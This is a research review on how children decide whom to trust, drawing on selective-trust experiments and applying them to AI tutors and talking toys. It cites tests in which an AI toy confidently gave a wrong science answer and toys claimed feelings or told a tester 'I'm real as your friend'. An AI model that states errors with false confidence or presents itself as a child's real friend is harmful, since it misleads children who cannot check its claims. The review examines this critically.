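# How children decide whom to trust, and what that implies for emotionally expressive AI tutors

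## Selective trust, expressive tutors and how calibrated trust is measured

Selective trust is the practice of believing some informants more than others based on cues such as whether they have been right before, how sure they sound or how kind they seem. An informant is any person or machine that tells a child something, and testimony is what the informant says, taken as a source of knowledge. Developmental psychologists have run experiments on selective trust since the early 2000s, mostly with preschoolers and at first with people as the informants. Robots, talking toys and chatbots are now informants too. Many of them have cheerful voices and use affectionate phrases, which raises the question of whether a machine's displayed feelings or apparent knowledge lead children to believe things they shouldn't.

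For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), adult testers at the American nonprofit put questions to three talking toys, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked one toy, a stuffed dinosaur named Bondu, to name the most abundant element in the Milky Way with a double-digit atomic number. It answered iron, and sounded sure. The correct answer is neon. The question is a bit advanced for a seven-year-old, but a child that age with Bondu as her tutor would need some way to judge whether to trust its answer. Her position would not be unusual. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, cites a survey in which 15% of parents of children up to age eight had already bought an AI toy.

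A child who asks a toy dinosaur about a galaxy has very little basis for judging its answer. She can't inspect the galaxy, she doesn't already know the answer, and the dinosaur sounds the same whether it is right or wrong. She has only indirect evidence: the toy may have been right about lions last week, it sounds knowledgeable and friendly, and no adult in the room has objected. She would be better able to catch an error about something she already knows. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, relays tests by NBC News in which some AI toys struggled to spell "apple". A seven-year-old who can spell the word has her own evidence that the toy is wrong.

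### Dependence, credulity and scepticism

Most of what children learn about the wider world resembles the neon question more than the apple one, because they must take somebody's word for it. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) give the examples of the shape of the Earth, the existence of germs and the brain's role in thinking. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* reports experiments in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from speakers who had said something informative, even though the children could not tell whether it was true, over speakers who had uttered only tautologies, which cannot be false. This preference is sensible for someone with a lot to learn, but it also favours chatbots, which can always offer something informative.

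Depending on testimony is different from credulity, which means accepting testimony despite available evidence against it. The seven-year-old who believes "iron" is not being credulous, because she has no evidence against it. *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* shows credulity in three-year-olds. An experimenter told some of them that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. They looked, found nothing, and still followed what the experimenter told them in later rounds. Other three-year-olds saw the experimenter put an arrow on the empty location instead, and they quickly learned to search in the other one. The children were much slower to learn from being misled when the experimenter misled them through speech. *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty* (Plate, Shutts and colleagues, 2021) found the same tendency in older children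 when they were unsure, as the dinosaur's owner is.

A child who doubted everything she was told would be protected from the false claim about iron, but she would never learn about germs. Children don't doubt everything, either. Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010), in *Children’s Selective Learning from Others*, credit them with "reasonable scepticism", and cite an experiment in which an adult looked at a picture of something familiar, such as a ball, and called it by the wrong name. Among 16-month-olds, 94% responded with the right one. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals* also makes a simple argument against the idea that children believe everything, which is that a child who did would be stuck as soon as two people disagreed. Young children do pick a side, and psychologists have built their main experimental method on how they choose.

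### Two informants or one

In a conflict task, two informants disagree and the child chooses whose claim to accept. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) summarises the first experiment from a well-known version that Koenig and Harris ran in 2005. Three- and four-year-olds watched a film in which two strangers named three familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The strangers then gave conflicting names to objects that the children did not know. Nurmsoo and colleagues describe a typical test item, a blue toy made of plastic tubes that one speaker might call a "blicket" and the other a "fendle". The experimenter can find out which speaker the child wants to ask, and then whose name for the object the child endorses.

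Because the names are made up, no child can know beforehand what a blicket is, so her choice can rest only on what she has noticed about the speakers. A group that has noticed nothing should side with each speaker about half the time. If the group sides with the accurate speaker much more often than that, the children have kept track of accuracy and used it.

The task can't show whether a child would reject the inaccurate speaker if nobody else were talking, because she has to choose somebody. Choosing "blicket" may mean that she thinks the other speaker is completely unreliable, or only that she thinks the first is slightly more reliable. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* reports three experiments on this question, with 182 three- and four-year-olds. When a speaker with a record of errors named an object and nobody contradicted the name,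 the children systematically accepted it. When a neutral newcomer also offered a name, they preferred the newcomer's. But when the newcomer was available and said nothing, the children accepted the inaccurate speaker's name without asking the newcomer. A parent who is reading in the same room while a child listens to a talking dinosaur is in roughly the same position as the silent newcomer.

A single-informant task removes the second speaker. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children’s and adults’ epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, defend it as closer to life, since children rarely have to choose between two people's competing claims. They tested 66 children aged four to seven with videos of a hiding game:

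1. A woman named Tracy looks into two opaque cups, one of which holds a sticker, and says which cup it is in.
2. The video pauses, and the child says where she thinks the sticker is.
3. The video resumes, and another woman tips both cups towards the camera. The sticker is in the cup Tracy did not name.
4. The game repeats with new cups, for six rounds in all, and Tracy is wrong in every one.

The children followed Tracy's first claim more often than chance. After she made one error, they went against her more often than not, and they kept doing so. A conflict task cannot measure this outright rejection of a lone informant.

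But because Tracy was never right, this design can't distinguish a child who distrusts everybody from one who has been paying attention. Telling them apart requires an informant who is right some of the time. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) used such an informant in a guessing game for 94 Italian children aged three to nine, whose partner was either an adult or a small humanoid robot, NAO. The partner guessed where a doll was hidden, and then the child guessed. The partner was right in the first phase, wrong in the second and right again in the third. The researchers counted how many rounds passed before the child followed the partner's guess, or declined to follow it, three times in a row.

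Children in Ronfard and Lane's study stopped trusting Tracy after one mistake, while other children went along with a speaker they had heard misname things. Age explains part of the difference. Ronfard and Lane note that three-year-olds tend to keep following the informant in cup games too, while four- and five-year-olds soon stop. The task probably also matters. When there are two cups, a child who disbelieves the claim can pick the other cup, but a child who disbelieves that an object is called a "blicket" still has no name for it. Doubting a fact about the Milky Way is more like doubting the name, because it doesn't give the child the right answer.

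Tipping the cups shows children whether an informant was right, but nobody does the equivalent when a tutor talks about chemistry. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how such feedback affects adults who discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation sided with a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and with a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants sided with the wrong assistant slightly more often, if anything. Seven-year-olds are unlikely to do better than these adults on questions outside their knowledge. A child's quick distrust of Tracy is therefore much better evidence of how the child responds to errors she discovers than of how she handles those she never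 discovers.

### What makes a tutor expressive

An expressive tutor is a teaching robot, character or chatbot designed to show emotion through voice, face, gesture or wording, whether or not it feels any. *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example. A robot called Tega read a picture book to 45 children with an average age of five and asked them questions as it read. About half the children heard a voice with a wide range of intonation and emotion, and the rest heard one as flat as an old speech synthesiser. The same actress recorded both voices and the robot moved the same way for both groups, so any difference between the groups should come from the voice.

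Social robots communicate through movement, gaze, gestures and facial expressions as well as voice, as Kory Westlund and colleagues point out. *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction* (Cano, Vásconez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 105 studies, excluding chatbots and on-screen characters. It concluded that researchers report too little about how their robots express emotion, so it is often hard to tell from a published study how a particular robot used these channels. A text chatbot has no face or posture, so it has to convey warmth through wording, praise and claims about its own feelings.

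It is easy to find products that claim to have feelings. When one of Common Sense Media's testers said they looked forward to their chats with the robot Miko 3, it answered that the chats "make me so happy". When a tester raised a worry about overuse, Bondu insisted "I'm real as your friend". These replies display emotion, but they are also statements that a child can believe or doubt, just like a claim about neon. Praise can work the same way, since "Great job!" after a wrong answer is friendly but is also false testimony about the answer.

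Warmth and apparent competence get confused, so they need to be measured separately. Warmth covers signs of friendliness, care and good intentions towards the child. Apparent competence is how able the informant seems, judging from past accuracy, stated knowledge or a confident manner. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* reviews research in which preschoolers used both kinds of cue to decide whom to learn from. A confident manner alone can have a small effect. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew only that one of two speakers sounded confident chose that speaker's answer in 58.8% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

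Children in Ronfard and Lane's study first rated Tracy very nice, on average. After she made six errors in a row, they still rated her a little nice and a little smart, but went against nearly everything she told them. Asking only whether they liked Tracy or thought her clever would have given the wrong idea of whether they believed her. A tutor's voice can also affect several impressions at once. A bright, energetic voice may sound both kinder and surer than a flat one, and an experiment that changes the voice without checking for this can't show which impression influenced the child.

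### The acceptance gap

The notion of calibrated trust comes from research on automation, where the practical problem was helping operators in workplaces decide when to rely on a machine. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives the criterion from that literature: trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness is what causes it. For a child and a tutor, this comes down to accepting what the tutor says when it is right, and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. Two shares capture this:

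- **A_right** is the share of the tutor's correct statements that the child accepts.
- **A_wrong** is the share of its wrong statements that the child accepts.

The acceptance gap is A_right − A_wrong. A child who accepts everything true and nothing false scores 1. A child who accepts everything scores 0, as does a child who accepts nothing. A negative gap means the child accepts false statements more often than true ones.

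In an invented example, two children each hear 20 statements from a tutor, ten right and ten wrong. Mina's tutor has a flat voice. Mina accepts seven of the right statements and two of the wrong ones, or 45% overall, and the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong statements is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Leo's tutor is cheerful and full of praise. Leo accepts nine of the right statements and seven of the wrong ones, or 80% overall, and his gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The cheerful tutor scores much higher on average trust, but Leo accepts five more wrong statements than Mina and only two more right ones.

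Researchers who study adults use much the same quantities. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and act on the difference, and they warn that measures of trust do not reveal it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares how far users follow an AI's suggestions when it is correct and when it is not. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has the closest counterparts. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that users switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right ones that they fail to switch to. In those terms, the acceptance gap is 1 minus their sum. The match is not exact, because *Adjust for Trust* counts only cases where the user first gave a different answer, and a child who has never seen a blicket has no first answer to switch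 from.

Asking children directly whether they trust the machine would be easier, but they may not mean the same thing by "trust" as the researcher does. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some of those aged 10 to 13 made chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. Children may also endorse a claim they don't believe. Among children in *The Quest for Truth* who had tested an experimenter's surprising claim and seen that it was false, 43% or 29%, depending on the experimenter, still endorsed it, possibly to be polite. Children may be polite to a friendly robot too, so a high A_wrong is more convincing when the child also acts on the false statement or passes up an easy chance to check it.

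The gap between the shares of true and false statements a child accepts can be the same for quite different children. Both 0.95 − 0.45 and 0.55 − 0.05 give a gap of 0.5, but the first child believes nearly half of the errors and the second misses nearly half of the truths. Studies should therefore report both shares alongside the gap. A gap of zero may not be a bad result for the child. If a tutor is right 95% of the time, a child who accepts everything ends up with 19 true beliefs for every false one. That is probably better than she would do by choosing at random what to believe, although she has no protection against the tutor's errors.

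A low gap can also arise for reasons outside the child's control. If the dinosaur says "iron" and "neon" in the same assured voice, even a careful child can't be expected to achieve a gap above zero on the Milky Way question. To tell the answers apart, she needs a cue that is linked to being right: prior knowledge, a way to check, an adult who speaks up, or a tutor that sounds unsure when it has reason to be.

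## Experiments with people: accuracy, knowledge and confidence

Psychologists have studied a speaker's record of accuracy more than any other cue. If one woman has just called a spoon a duck and another has called it a spoon, a child has some reason to prefer the second woman's name for an object the child has never seen. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments, with 119 three- and four-year-olds, that tested whether children use this kind of evidence.

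The first experiment used the film with one stranger who was always right and one who was always wrong. Four-year-olds could predict which stranger would be right in future, and they chose to ask the accurate one about new objects and accepted her names for them. Three-year-olds did none of this reliably. In the second experiment, the unreliable speaker admitted that she didn't know the names of familiar objects instead of naming them wrongly, and both age groups preferred the other speaker. In the third experiment, children also used the speakers' records at naming things to decide whom to believe about what a new object was for.

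Surprisingly, three-year-olds could use ignorance but not error as a cue, even though calling a spoon a duck seems a worse failure than not knowing what it is. Koenig and Harris suggested that to make sense of an error, a child must understand that people can believe false things, which most three-year-olds don't yet understand. "I don't know" is easier to interpret. Whatever the explanation, even three-year-olds can use an admission of ignorance if the speaker makes one.

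### Avoiding errors and counting them

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), tested the false-belief explanation and found little support for it. They showed 41 children a crayon box that turned out to hold birthday candles, and asked what a friend who had never looked inside would expect to find. Most three-year-olds thought the friend would expect candles. Yet the 18 children who got every question of this kind wrong still favoured the more accurate speaker in the films, except when both speakers had made mistakes. The three-year-olds also did better than those in Koenig and Harris's first experiment, possibly because the films were easier to follow. The experimenter identified each woman by the colour of her shirt, and the women kept the same seats and named four familiar objects instead of three.

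Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each woman was right, because few people outside a laboratory are right or wrong every time. They ran a second experiment with 57 new children to check the results of the first. The table shows the percentage of choices in which children accepted the more accurate woman's name for a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

| How often the two speakers had been right | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
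|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% (second experiment) | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate of two speakers only if she had made no mistakes. If she had been wrong once in four tries, they did not prefer her even to a woman who had been wrong every time. Pasquini and colleagues infer that three-year-olds start by trusting everyone and then stop trusting anybody who makes an error, so they have no basis for choosing between two speakers who have both made errors.

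A group of children who had lost track of the speakers would also score 50%. But when the experimenter asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected that this was true of both. That sounds more like distrust of both than confusion. Distrust doesn't explain why, when the speakers had been right 75% and 25% of the time, three-year-olds picked out the better one in 68% of their direct judgements but accepted her names only 51% of the time. The researchers had no explanation for this. Perhaps three-year-olds can notice that one speaker is better before they can use that knowledge to decide whose names to accept.

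Four-year-olds seem to compare how often each speaker errs. Suppose a child starts both speakers at zero and takes off a point for each error. After the film in which one speaker is always right and the other always wrong, the scores are 0 and −4. When the speakers are right 75% and 25% of the time, the scores are −1 and −3, so the gap shrinks from four points to two. Four-year-olds' preference was weakest here, as we would expect if they scored speakers this way. The first experiment had left open a simpler explanation, that four-year-olds trust anyone who is always right and distrust anyone who is always wrong, without counting errors. Neither rule applies to speakers who are right 75% and 25% of the time, so children who relied on these rules should have guessed. Instead, the four-year-olds accepted the better speaker's names slightly but reliably more often, although they did no better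 than chance at choosing whom to ask.

These results don't settle whether four-year-olds count errors or track the proportion of statements that are wrong. Pasquini and colleagues propose a test with three speakers. Speaker A is right in four of four statements, B in four of eight, and C in none of four. B and C have each made four errors, so a child who counts errors should trust them equally, while a child who tracks proportions should prefer B.

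How children weigh errors matters for a tutor because it talks so much. A tutor that makes 1,000 statements in a month and gets 95% right has made 50 errors, while a cousin who says four things about space, all wrong, has made only four. A child who counts errors should therefore trust the cousin over the tutor about planets. A three-year-old who stops trusting anyone after one mistake would have given up on the tutor on the first day, if she had noticed the mistake.

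### When a familiar teacher gets it wrong

The women in these films were strangers, and children might forgive more in someone they know. Corriveau and Harris tested this with 61 children aged three to five, by filming the children's own teacher beside a teacher from another preschool or classroom. All three age groups at first preferred their own teacher's names for new objects. Then the two teachers named a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. For half the children, the familiar teacher got all four right and the other got all four wrong, and for the rest it was the reverse. Finally, the teachers disagreed about more new objects.

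Among children who had watched their own teacher make four errors, the share of choices in her favour changed as follows:

- Three-year-olds went from 66% to 57%.
- Four-year-olds went from 68% to 52%.
- Five-year-olds went from 79% to 15%.

Only the five-year-olds' drop was statistically significant. When the familiar teacher had been right, four-year-olds' acceptance of her names rose from 63% to 93%, while three-year-olds' barely changed. Each of these groups had only ten or eleven children, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the pattern across ages is clear enough. Three-year-olds relied on familiarity, four-year-olds used both familiarity and past accuracy, and five-year-olds relied on past accuracy.

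The younger children also tended to change their answers in their own teacher's favour. Immediately after her errors, three-year-olds answered 67% of questions about the two teachers' accuracy correctly. When the experimenter asked again a few minutes later, they were right only 27% of the time, often because they now said that their own teacher had been good at answering. Four-year-olds fell from 75% to 54%, but five-year-olds stayed at 90% or above. Corriveau and Harris suggest that the younger children misremembered what didn't fit their existing view of their teacher. About half of the children whose own teacher had erred also excused her by saying that she was "just pretending". About a quarter of those who had seen the unfamiliar teacher err said the same of her, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

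A tutor that a child uses every day is likely to have the same advantage. The experiment suggests that four- and five-year-olds can stop favoring a familiar tutor, but it took four blatant errors in a row, made next to somebody who gave the right answers. Among the three- and four-year-olds, it made no difference how close the teachers rated their relationship with the child. This is weak evidence that closeness doesn't matter, because both teachers reported being fairly close to nearly every child.

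### Confident and wrong

Sounding confident is easier than building a record of accuracy. The earlier experiment in which preschoolers slightly favoured a confident speaker, *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* by Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), also tested confidence against accuracy. Among four- and five-year-olds, the older the child, the more they relied on the speaker who had been right over the one who sounded confident.

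In *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Ottawa, Fobert (2024) asked what children take confidence to mean. In the first study, 84 children aged three to eight watched two women name five pictures that the children couldn't see. One woman raised a finger and said, "Oh I know, that's a dress!", while the other shrugged and guessed. The children then sorted cards, each with a picture and a right or wrong written name, by which woman they thought had written the name.

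Six- to eight-year-olds gave 66% of the correct cards to the confident woman and 60% of the incorrect ones to the hesitant woman, so they expected confidence and knowledge to go together. Three- to five-year-olds made no reliable distinction. They probably noticed the difference in manner, because in a related task 26 four- and five-year-olds accepted the confident woman's names for new objects in 73% of trials. Preschoolers seem to follow a confident speaker without necessarily concluding that she knows more.

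In the second study, 87 other children could see the pictures. The confident woman was now wrong about four of the five, and the hesitant woman was right about all of them. Six- to eight-year-olds reversed their judgements, giving 77% of the correct cards to the hesitant woman and 86% of the incorrect ones to the confident woman. Three- to five-year-olds gave 61% of the incorrect cards to the confident woman but did no better than chance with the correct ones.

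Fobert says that accuracy drives the judgements of children from three to eight, but this overstates the result for the youngest. In the breakdown by year of age, three- and four-year-olds gave the confident woman 50% and 53% of the incorrect cards, about what guessing would produce, while five-year-olds gave her 83%. Accuracy begins to outweigh confidence at about five, roughly a year after children can compare the error rates of two speakers who sound equally sure. The age of five is approximate because there were only 13 five-year-olds, but it agrees with the trend that Brosseau-Liard and colleagues found.

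The older children drew wider conclusions from accuracy than from confidence. In the first study, they thought only that the confident woman knew more words. In the second, they thought the hesitant, accurate woman knew more words and more facts, and was kinder. Fobert finds it "somewhat reassuring" that children draw such narrow conclusions from confidence and drop them so easily. But this reassurance applies only when children can see the pictures. In the first study they couldn't, and the six- to eight-year-olds, who had learned to expect confident speakers to know more, would have been easier to mislead than the preschoolers.

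### A speaker nobody contradicts

All of these children had two speakers to choose from. Some researchers think that when there is only one, young children start with a strong inclination to believe her. Jaswal and colleagues concluded from the sticker experiment with three-year-olds that children have a specific bias towards trusting what people say, beyond any general trust in what people show them. *How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) describes later work in which Jaswal and colleagues found that children's trust in false statements over their own experience was related to their performance on tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a ready response. On this account, a child may know that a statement is false but be unable to stop herself from acting on it.

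Sobel and Finiasz doubt that young children are so credulous. They combined 63 papers on how children learn words from different speakers, covering 6,525 children, most of them between two and five. Even the youngest children responded appropriately more often than chance when they had followed a single speaker, and they did better than children of the same age who had to keep track of two. The averages are roughly 67% with one speaker and 61% with two, converted from the log-odds in the analysis. The difference disappeared from age four.

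This seems to contradict *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants*, in which three- and four-year-olds accepted names from a lone speaker with a record of errors. Sobel and Finiasz included that work in their analysis and don't dispute its findings. Part of the disagreement may come from their scoring, which generally counted a response as appropriate if it followed the more competent speaker. A child who believes everybody meets that standard whenever the lone speaker is reliable, so the average can be high even if children are quite credulous.

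Children can also quickly stop believing a lone speaker. Jaffer and Ma (2015), in *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants*, cite research in which young children no longer accepted an adult's false statement if they had already seen that adult be unreliable once. Similarly, four- to seven-year-olds stopped following Tracy after one wrong cup. Together, the experiments suggest that children believe a lone speaker by default, and stop when they have seen her make a mistake and have another answer available. A child alone with a talking toy often hasn't seen it make a mistake and has no other answer available.

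### How large the effect is

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds. Children favoured the more knowledgeable speaker, with medium-to-large effects, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to accept what that speaker said. An earlier review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), reports the effect of past accuracy alone using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The median d for accepting the accurate speaker's claims was 0.61 at age three and 0.96 at age four. For choosing whom to ask, it was 0.60 at age three and 0.80 at age four.

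These medians come largely from experiments in which the speakers had very different records, and the effect shrinks as the records get closer. The statistics published by Pasquini and colleagues imply a d of about 2.0 for four-year-olds who chose between a speaker who had always been right and one who had always been wrong. When the speakers had been right 75% and 25% of the time, d was about 0.4. For three-year-olds, the two values were about 0.6 and almost zero.

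The effect looks less impressive as a percentage than as d. Across the 228 groups and conditions in which speakers differed only in accuracy or expertise, Sobel and Finiasz found that children accepted the better speaker's word 67% of the time, where chance is usually 50%. Even in experiments designed to make one speaker obviously better, about a third of choices went the other way. Some of the 67% may reflect a wish to be consistent, because children were more likely to accept the better speaker's word if the experimenter had first asked them which speaker they would like to ask. This effect grew with age.

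Other cues can cancel much of the effect of accuracy. Children accepted the more competent speaker's word 55% of the time when a cue such as accent, age or a confident manner favoured the other speaker, compared with 77% when the cues agreed. When an accurate speaker had a competing social disadvantage, the 2019 review found median effects of −0.03 for whom children asked and −0.17 for whose answers they accepted, so accuracy no longer gave the speaker an advantage. In the 2020 meta-analysis, however, four- to six-year-olds still systematically preferred a knowledgeable speaker with negative social characteristics to a less knowledgeable one with positive characteristics, though three-year-olds did not.

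The two large analyses disagree about what changes with age. Tong, Wang and Danovitch found that children become more likely to accept the knowledgeable speaker's claims between ages three and four. Sobel and Finiasz found no overall relation between age and acceptance, but age did predict how well children chose whom to ask (odds ratio 1.32) and how well they judged who had been good at answering (1.18), where 1 would mean no relation. Sobel and Finiasz included children under three and treated age as continuous, which may account for the difference. If they are right, preschoolers improve mainly at knowing whom to ask for information, a skill that is of little use to a child alone with one tutor.

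Sobel and Finiasz also compared speakers who appeared in person, on film, in photographs or as puppets, and found no reliable difference in how selectively children accepted the speakers' claims. Children evidently don't need a live person in front of them to keep track of who was right.

### Real stakes, long records and errors a child can't see

*Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* reports a preregistered field study in which the child's choice would have mattered a great deal if the situation had been real, unlike the choice of whether to call a rubber squeegee a "toma" or a "gobi". An adult stranger approached 240 three- to six-year-olds at their school, told each child something that the child knew to be either true or false, and then tried to lure the child to another place on the grounds.

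Children were less willing to leave with a female stranger if she had got her facts wrong, and this effect grew with age. They were reluctant to leave with a male stranger whether or not he had been right. So children also use accuracy outside the laboratory, when they have only one speaker to judge and the decision matters. But a stranger who knows a few true facts about a school is no safer to leave with than one who doesn't, and the children, especially the older ones, treated evidence of a woman's knowledge as a reason to go with her. A tutor that spells well could likewise gain undeserved trust when it gives advice about a friendship.

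Children in the laboratory also usually judged a speaker on only three to five statements, and the speakers differed sharply in accuracy. The closest pair that four-year-olds told apart had been right 75% and 25% of the time. A parent choosing between two tutors is more likely to face accuracies of, say, 95% and 85%. Over four statements, the better tutor would make no mistakes 81% of the time and the worse 52% of the time, so a child who heard four from each would often have no basis for choosing. She would need a much longer record, and she would have to remember it. She may manage part of that, as Pasquini and colleagues cite a follow-up in which three- and four-year-olds still favoured the accurate speaker a week later. But a real informant's reliability also fluctuates, as Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out, so the child has to keep revising her opinion. A tutor may be excellent at fractions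 and poor at history, or change overnight with a software update.

Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether the children took errors such as calling a brush a plate for jokes, lies or honest mistakes. They suspect that the reason for an error may not matter much, and compare the case of Tony Blair, who lost the public's trust over Iraq's weapons even though people couldn't tell whether he had lied or been misinformed. The reason probably does matter for a tutor, because a child who thinks the tutor is being silly has no cause to doubt its next answer about chemistry.

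The most important limit is that researchers chose errors the children could recognise. Every child in Corriveau and Harris's experiments correctly named the spoon, bottle, brush and doll, whatever the teachers said. In most of these experiments, a second speaker also said the right answer aloud. A child who did not know the word "brush" could not have used that object to tell which teacher was wrong.

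## Experiments with people: kindness and displayed emotion

Children who can't recognise a speaker's error can still notice whether the speaker is nice to them, and they use this cue early. Mascaro and Sperber found that children as young as three preferred a benevolent speaker's testimony to a malevolent one's (*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, 2009). In the meta-analyses by Tong and colleagues, a speaker's positive social characteristics and knowledge each had a medium-to-large effect on the trust of three- to six-year-olds. Doebel and Koenig (2013) found that preschoolers favoured informants who had behaved well over those who had behaved badly, but the effects were smaller.

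Children's preference for kind speakers does no harm when the kind speaker also knows the answer. To find out how strong the preference is, researchers have to make the knowledgeable speaker unpleasant.

### Kindness against expertise

*When do children trust the expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013) reports three experiments, which Jarrett (2013) describes in *Young children trust kindness over expertise*. In the first, 48 children aged three to five met twin men, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles. The men gave different names for obscure objects, some of which related to one man's field. Four- and five-year-olds modestly favoured the man with the relevant expertise, while three-year-olds struggled to do so.

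In the second experiment, one man also acted nice and the other nasty, using posture, facial expression and tone of voice. Children accepted the nice man's names 70% of the time and favoured the relevant expert only if he was nice. In the third, the experimenters told the children outright that one of the men had no relevant expertise. Children accepted the nice man's names 62% of the time, and 65% when he was also the expert. Niceness therefore raised acceptance about 12 percentage points above guessing, and knowing the subject added about three.

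The comparison slightly favored niceness over expertise, because children had to remember who knew about eagles but could see and hear who was nice. A nice man was also always paired with a nasty one, so we can't tell from the result whether children were drawn to the smile or put off by the scowl. Landrum and colleagues raised both possibilities. The difference matters a good deal for tutors, because parents choose between warm and neutral ones, not hostile ones, and no child in these experiments heard from a neutral man.

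The same three researchers found a different result in 2015, with 187 children aged three to five. A mean but competent speaker and a nice but incompetent one gave conflicting names for new objects. Children accepted the two speakers' names equally often when the experimenters conveyed competence by describing what each speaker had done before, but preferred the mean, competent speaker when the experimenters used trait words instead. According to Yale Daily News, which interviewed the lead author, Angie Johnston, children knew whom to trust only once somebody had told them who was accurate. Children's choices were also related to how well they could judge competence, but not to how well they could judge kindness.

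The evidence suggests that preschoolers rely on kindness when they find competence hard to judge, so "kindness beats expertise" looks too strong as a general rule. Three-year-olds find competence hardest to judge, which would explain why Tong and colleagues found that only children aged four and over put knowledge ahead of social appeal. Older children may also rely on kindness when a question gives them few other clues, as the Milky Way question does.

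### The halo effect

Perhaps children follow kind speakers because they think kind people know more. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which people assume that someone with one good quality has others. Cain, Heyman and Walker found in 1997 that four- and five-year-olds expected a nice child to be smarter and more athletic than a mean one. Knowledge can also make someone seem kinder, as in Fobert's study, where six- to eight-year-olds judged the more accurate woman to be kinder.

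*Content counts* (Marble and Boseovski, 2020) cites an experiment on the halo effect by Lane, Wellman and Gelman (2013), with 81 children aged three to six and 26 adults. The participants chose between two informants with opposite traits, such as an honest one and a dishonest one. Children and adults alike preferred to ask and believe people who were nice, smart or honest, which is reasonable. But children under five also mistakenly credited people who had good traits with knowledge that those people had had no opportunity to acquire.

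Marble and Boseovski describe experiments by Danovitch and Keil (2007) in which children aged five, seven and nine chose an adviser for either a moral dilemma, such as whether to take turns, or a scientific one, such as whether to replace an ingredient in baking. One adviser was good with people. The other was intelligent and knew about science but was less good with people. Seven- and nine-year-olds generally matched the adviser to the problem, but their mistakes tended to favour the adviser who was good with people. Five-year-olds showed no systematic preference.

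In a further experiment, Danovitch and Keil asked children what qualities a person would need to resolve each dilemma. Children thought scientific ability was necessary only for the scientific dilemmas, but caring about other people's feelings was necessary for all of them, including those about baking.

The halo effect probably isn't the whole explanation. If children followed the nice man only because they assumed he was knowledgeable, telling them that he wasn't should have stopped them. Landrum and colleagues told them this in the third experiment, and it barely helped. Some psychologists also doubt that preschoolers reason much from traits. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) cite evidence that kindergartners rarely describe people by their traits, and that five-year-olds are less systematic than seven- and eight-year-olds at predicting a character's behavior from past behavior. A four-year-old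 may follow the nice man simply because she likes him, without having drawn any conclusion about his intelligence.

### Good news from a mean girl

A speaker's kindness is also different from the pleasantness of what they say. A teacher can be kind and still criticize a pupil's essay, or dislike the pupil and praise it. Janet Boseovski and her colleagues have spent years studying how children respond to positive testimony, meaning claims that somebody or something is good.

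Croce and Boseovski (2020), in *Trait or testimony?*, set a speaker's kindness against the positivity of what she said. They told 123 children aged four to eight about Mary, who had painted a picture that the children couldn't see. Amy, who was "really nice" and had taken many art classes, said that it looked very bad. Colleen, who was "really mean" and had taken just as many, said that it looked very good. The children then said who was right, whom they would ask about another painting, and whom they would rather have as a friend. The percentages below are calculated from the group sizes and test statistics in the paper.

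| Age | Thought the mean girl was right | Would ask the mean girl next time | Would rather befriend the mean girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 71% | 46% |
| 5 | 72% | 40% | 28% |
| 6 | 84% | 72% | 46% |
| 7 | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| 8 | 96% | 67% | 33% |
| All | 79% | 65% | 39% |

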